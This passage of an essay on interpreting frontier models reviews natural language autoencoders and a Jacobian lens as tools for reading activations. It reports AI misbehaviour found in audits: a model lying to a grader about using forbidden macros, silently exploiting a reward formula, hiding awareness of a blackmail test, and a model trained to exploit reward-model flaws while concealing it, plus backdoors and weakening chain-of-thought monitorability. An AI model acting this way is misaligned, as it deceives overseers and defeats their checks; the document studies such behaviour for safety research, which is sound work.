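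A readable proof can differ from the one a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had released a written proof and a computer-checked Lean proof, and the paper showed that the two don't correspond. The computer's check is therefore no evidence that the written proof is correct. A model's explanation of its own reasoning could also differ from the actual reasoning, and there would be no formal version to compare it with.

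To learn about the concepts themselves, researchers would have to record a model's activations while it works on such a problem, find the features that led to the decisive step, and see whether mathematicians can describe them. They could then try teaching those features to other mathematicians, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters.

The proof checker Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof has to establish. Nobody has defined "no harmful goals" that exactly for a model, so auditors can't use a proof checker to settle whether a model has any and have to understand at least part of the model.

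## Where current frontier models sit on the curve

The Claude model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis is better than nearly all mathematicians at some kinds of proof. But frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, have uneven skills, as GPT-3 did, so this doesn't mean the whole model is past the peak of Olah's curve.

The gaps can be large even within one subject. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a maths problem on which Claude Opus 4.6 kept calculating the correct answer, 24, but kept giving 48. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives two examples that differ even more. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a protein's raw sequence, its activations indicate the protein's biological function, which hardly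 anyone could tell by looking, but its activations also indicate 39, 41 and 43 as well as 40 when it silently counts the characters in a 40-character line.

Drawing a separate curve for each skill doesn't fully solve this problem, because skills share concepts. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers replaced a model's representation of France with its representation of China. The same replacement switched the model's answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, replacements like this gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

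Like AlphaZero, a model could be superhuman at a task mainly because of how it combines familiar concepts. It makes more sense to place a model's individual concepts on the curve than the model as a whole.

How readable a concept is depends on more than how familiar it is to people. The replacements worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers, even though few concepts are more familiar. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other format, or the researchers' method may represent them badly.

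### Turning activations into text and back

If frontier models had already moved far beyond human concepts, people should struggle to describe their activations in words. A natural language autoencoder is a tool that attempts such descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one for Opus 4.6 in four steps:

1. They ran text through the model and recorded its activations at one token, about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
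2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, received those activations in place of a word in a fixed prompt and wrote an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, read only the explanation and tried to produce the original activations.
4. Training adjusted both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training. In early runs without this preparation, some explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

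The researchers set up the verbalizer to write explanations in plain English, so their plain wording is not evidence that the model has human concepts. Explanations are better evidence when they lead to something researchers can confirm by other means.

#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Several explanations did so when Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and later found such data.

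In another test, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse-autoencoder features, supported this account.

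The explanations also indicated when the model represented its situation as a test. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, so it could have blackmailed him. It didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any token referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote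 to be more realistic. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because sampling more tokens would flag more transcripts.

The researchers also edited some explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

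These results are good evidence that some of a frontier model's unspoken states correspond to ideas people already have, such as tests, rewards and a user's native language. Individual statements in the explanations are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. It made false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens, because these are more often correct.

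#### What the explanations leave out

The reconstruction score is the nearest thing to a measure of how much the text misses:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

The scale runs from 0 to 1, as it did for the chess probes. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 before their main training and 0.6 to 0.8 after it, so they still missed 20% to 40% of the variation. Variation is measured here in squared distances, so if 30% is missing, the typical error is about 55% as long as the typical distance from the mean (√0.3 ≈ 0.55).

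Some of the missing share reflects limited training, so it doesn't estimate how much of the model is alien. Scores kept rising as training continued, and an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 chips. The 500-token limit is also too short to cover every detail of a long conversation, even if each detail has a name.

The recovered share could contain alien concepts too. The reconstructor is a copy of part of the network, so it can fill in whatever usually accompanies a topic. If the model always used some nameless concept when it read about prime numbers, the reconstructor could restore that concept from the words "prime numbers" alone. The score would count the concept as recovered even though nobody had described it.

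A high score doesn't show that the explanation is true, either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had been started on entirely implausible statements. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as ones started on plausible statements, yet 99.3% of the statements they produced were implausible. The method was more robust to milder flaws in the starting text, such as irrelevant statements.

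Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their explanations worked as a secret code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. They paraphrased the explanations, reordered the points and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly, so the information is not in the exact wording. But this check would not catch false statements that serve as consistent labels, because these changes preserve the meaning of false statements too.

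Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three Claude models in the study, had the lowest reconstruction scores. This is weak evidence that it sits on the falling side of Olah's curve, because the researchers gave each autoencoder a different amount of training and warn against treating the three as a comparison of model sizes. The Opus autoencoder also did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations revealed facts the researchers already knew.

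A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which makes it behave differently when a secret trigger appears. The model may be unable to name the trigger, although other methods can detect it. An autoencoder might also miss the trigger, since its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model. A trigger can be an ordinary phrase, so a model's failure to describe something doesn't mean people have no words for it.

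### The words a model is ready to use

Anthropic's second method, the Jacobian lens, involves no written explanation. It lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to use, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations* explains the calculation. Suppose **h** is the list of activations at one layer. The researchers measure how a small change in each number in **h** would change the activations at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Then they calculate

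word scores = output step(*J* **h**)

The output step normally turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention something from the effect of any one prompt.

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In Opus 4.5, they followed the whole calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, during which the model's leading number was first 21, then 42, then 49.

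They repeated the replacement on 50 questions that depend on an unstated fact. The replacement produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. These results show no sign that human words have less influence on the reasoning of stronger models. But the questions cover easy facts, and the researchers chose them because they already knew the intermediate step. The results therefore provide little evidence about concepts the models might use on problems that people can't solve.

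#### The nine-tenths outside the lens

The lens accounts for only a small part of a model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space. About 25 words are strongly active at any moment, and combinations of that many lens directions never explain more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. Even when the researchers recorded the model's full representation of a named concept, a median of only 6% to 7% was in the J-space.

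That small part nevertheless accounts for most of the concept's effect when the model reports on something or reasons with it. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In another, it had to answer a question that depends on an unstated fact. The table shows how often replacing each part of a concept had the intended effect, which was to put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in the naming task, or to make the new answer the most likely one in the question task.

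| What the researchers replaced | Naming an item | Question with an unstated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

Even the effect in the last row mostly passes through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed, the effect fell to zero for naming and to 6% for the questions.

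Even for a concept with an everyday name, most of the representation is outside the J-space, so the other nine-tenths of a model's activity isn't necessarily alien. In another experiment, the model continued a passage and broke each line at about the right column, so it must have been tracking the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers instead asked how long the line was, which used the same information for a different task.

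A similar split appeared with languages. The researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The lens therefore lets an auditor see much of a model's deliberate reasoning, but it can miss routine processing even when it uses familiar concepts.

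Some of what the lens misses is due to limitations of the tool itself. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings. This version finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

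Like Network Dissection, both versions are limited to a fixed list, here the model's vocabulary, so the J-space percentages can't be used to estimate how many alien concepts a model has.

### Three causes of growing difficulty

Other evidence suggests that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get, but that turning activations into text was going better. Anthropic was already using such tools to monitor its models, though the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

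Lindsey was also worried about monitorability, or how well an observer can detect problems from a model's outputs and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

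At least three different problems could make a model harder to oversee, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | What an inspector would find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many parts | Parts that make sense one at a time, but more than anyone can check | More labour, or AI assistants |
| Unspoken reasoning | Familiar steps in the activations that are missing from the written reasoning | Tools that read activations |
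| Alien concepts | Parts that clearly affect the model's behaviour but fit no human description | Studying the concepts and teaching them to people |

The inverted-U hypothesis predicts only an increase in alien concepts. The other two problems could get worse even in a model whose concepts were all familiar.

The number of parts is a serious obstacle even for tools that produce plain English. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to explain every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Explaining a transcript of that length would produce about 5 million tokens, or nearly 4 million words, for just one layer. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 250 hours.

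The findings on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra concern what models write, not how well people can understand what happens inside them. Unspoken reasoning can be ordinary, as when Opus 4.5 silently went from 21 to 42 to 49. During training, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The model never wrote down a reason, but the autoencoder's explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader, which is a motive that is easy to understand.

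Unspoken reasoning could still make alien concepts more likely. A model that has to write down each step must put it into words, at least roughly, but a model that can solve the same problem silently can use steps that have no words. The J-space experiments suggest that models' silent reasoning still relied on word-like concepts in 2025, but most of the experiments used Sonnet 4.5. A more direct test would apply the lens to Mythos 5.2 on problems that it can solve silently and earlier models can't. If replacing words redirected its reasoning on easy problems but not on those, even with better lenses, alien concepts would be a plausible explanation.

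An interpretability method can also fail on a stronger model for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave two models the first line of a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", and edited the explanations of their activations to refer to a mouse. They then replaced each model's activations with a reconstruction from the edited text. This consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5 but had no effect in the much stronger Opus 4.6. The choice of layer may explain the difference, because the Haiku autoencoder read a layer where earlier research had found the model planning its rhymes, and the Opus autoencoder did not. When the researchers instead added the difference between the two reconstructions to Opus's activations, they changed the rhyme about half the time.

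None of these findings is good evidence that frontier models have become harder to interpret because their concepts are alien to people. The findings don't show that the models are still at the peak of the curve either, because researchers mostly tested the models on tasks that people understand.

### Why two teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, a year before Lindsey's update, that it was moving away from full reverse-engineering. A change of plan like this at a leading company would be indirect evidence for the falling side of the curve if the team had made it because stronger models were too hard to interpret. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives reasons that have more to do with methods and usefulness than with the models' concepts.

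The team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious reverse-engineering had made, in its own work and elsewhere. It also found that most existing techniques did poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complicated environments, long chains of thought and models that act on their own. The complaint is partly about the models themselves, since larger models and longer chains of thought have more parts to examine. The team does not list unfamiliar concepts among its reasons.

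The team sees stronger models as an advantage because researchers can now run experiments on questions once out of reach. For example, they can give a model a hidden goal and see whether an interpretability method finds it. Nanda, who leads the team, began the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on how Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, a behaviour that a weaker model might not have shown.

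The team's other main theme is usefulness. It argues that interpretability researchers can easily produce work that makes no real progress, so they should choose a measurable task related to safety and try the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers add that they don't need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact. That is a judgement about what safety work requires, and it would make sense even if complete understanding were possible. The advice to try reading the chain of thought is in tension with Lindsey's expectation that this method will become less dependable.

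Some researchers still aim to understand networks completely from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between this ambitious approach and the pragmatic one, and argues that each side is missing something.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much can depend on the method. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden aim. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, without admitting it. AI agents had to discover why the model behaved this way.

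Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the wider idea of exploiting reward models. Both tools examined the same layer of the same model, so alien concepts can't explain the difference. Natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer also missed the wider idea, although they often described the individual habits. An auditor who had used only those might have concluded that the model's motive was beyond human understanding, even though it was visible a few layers earlier.
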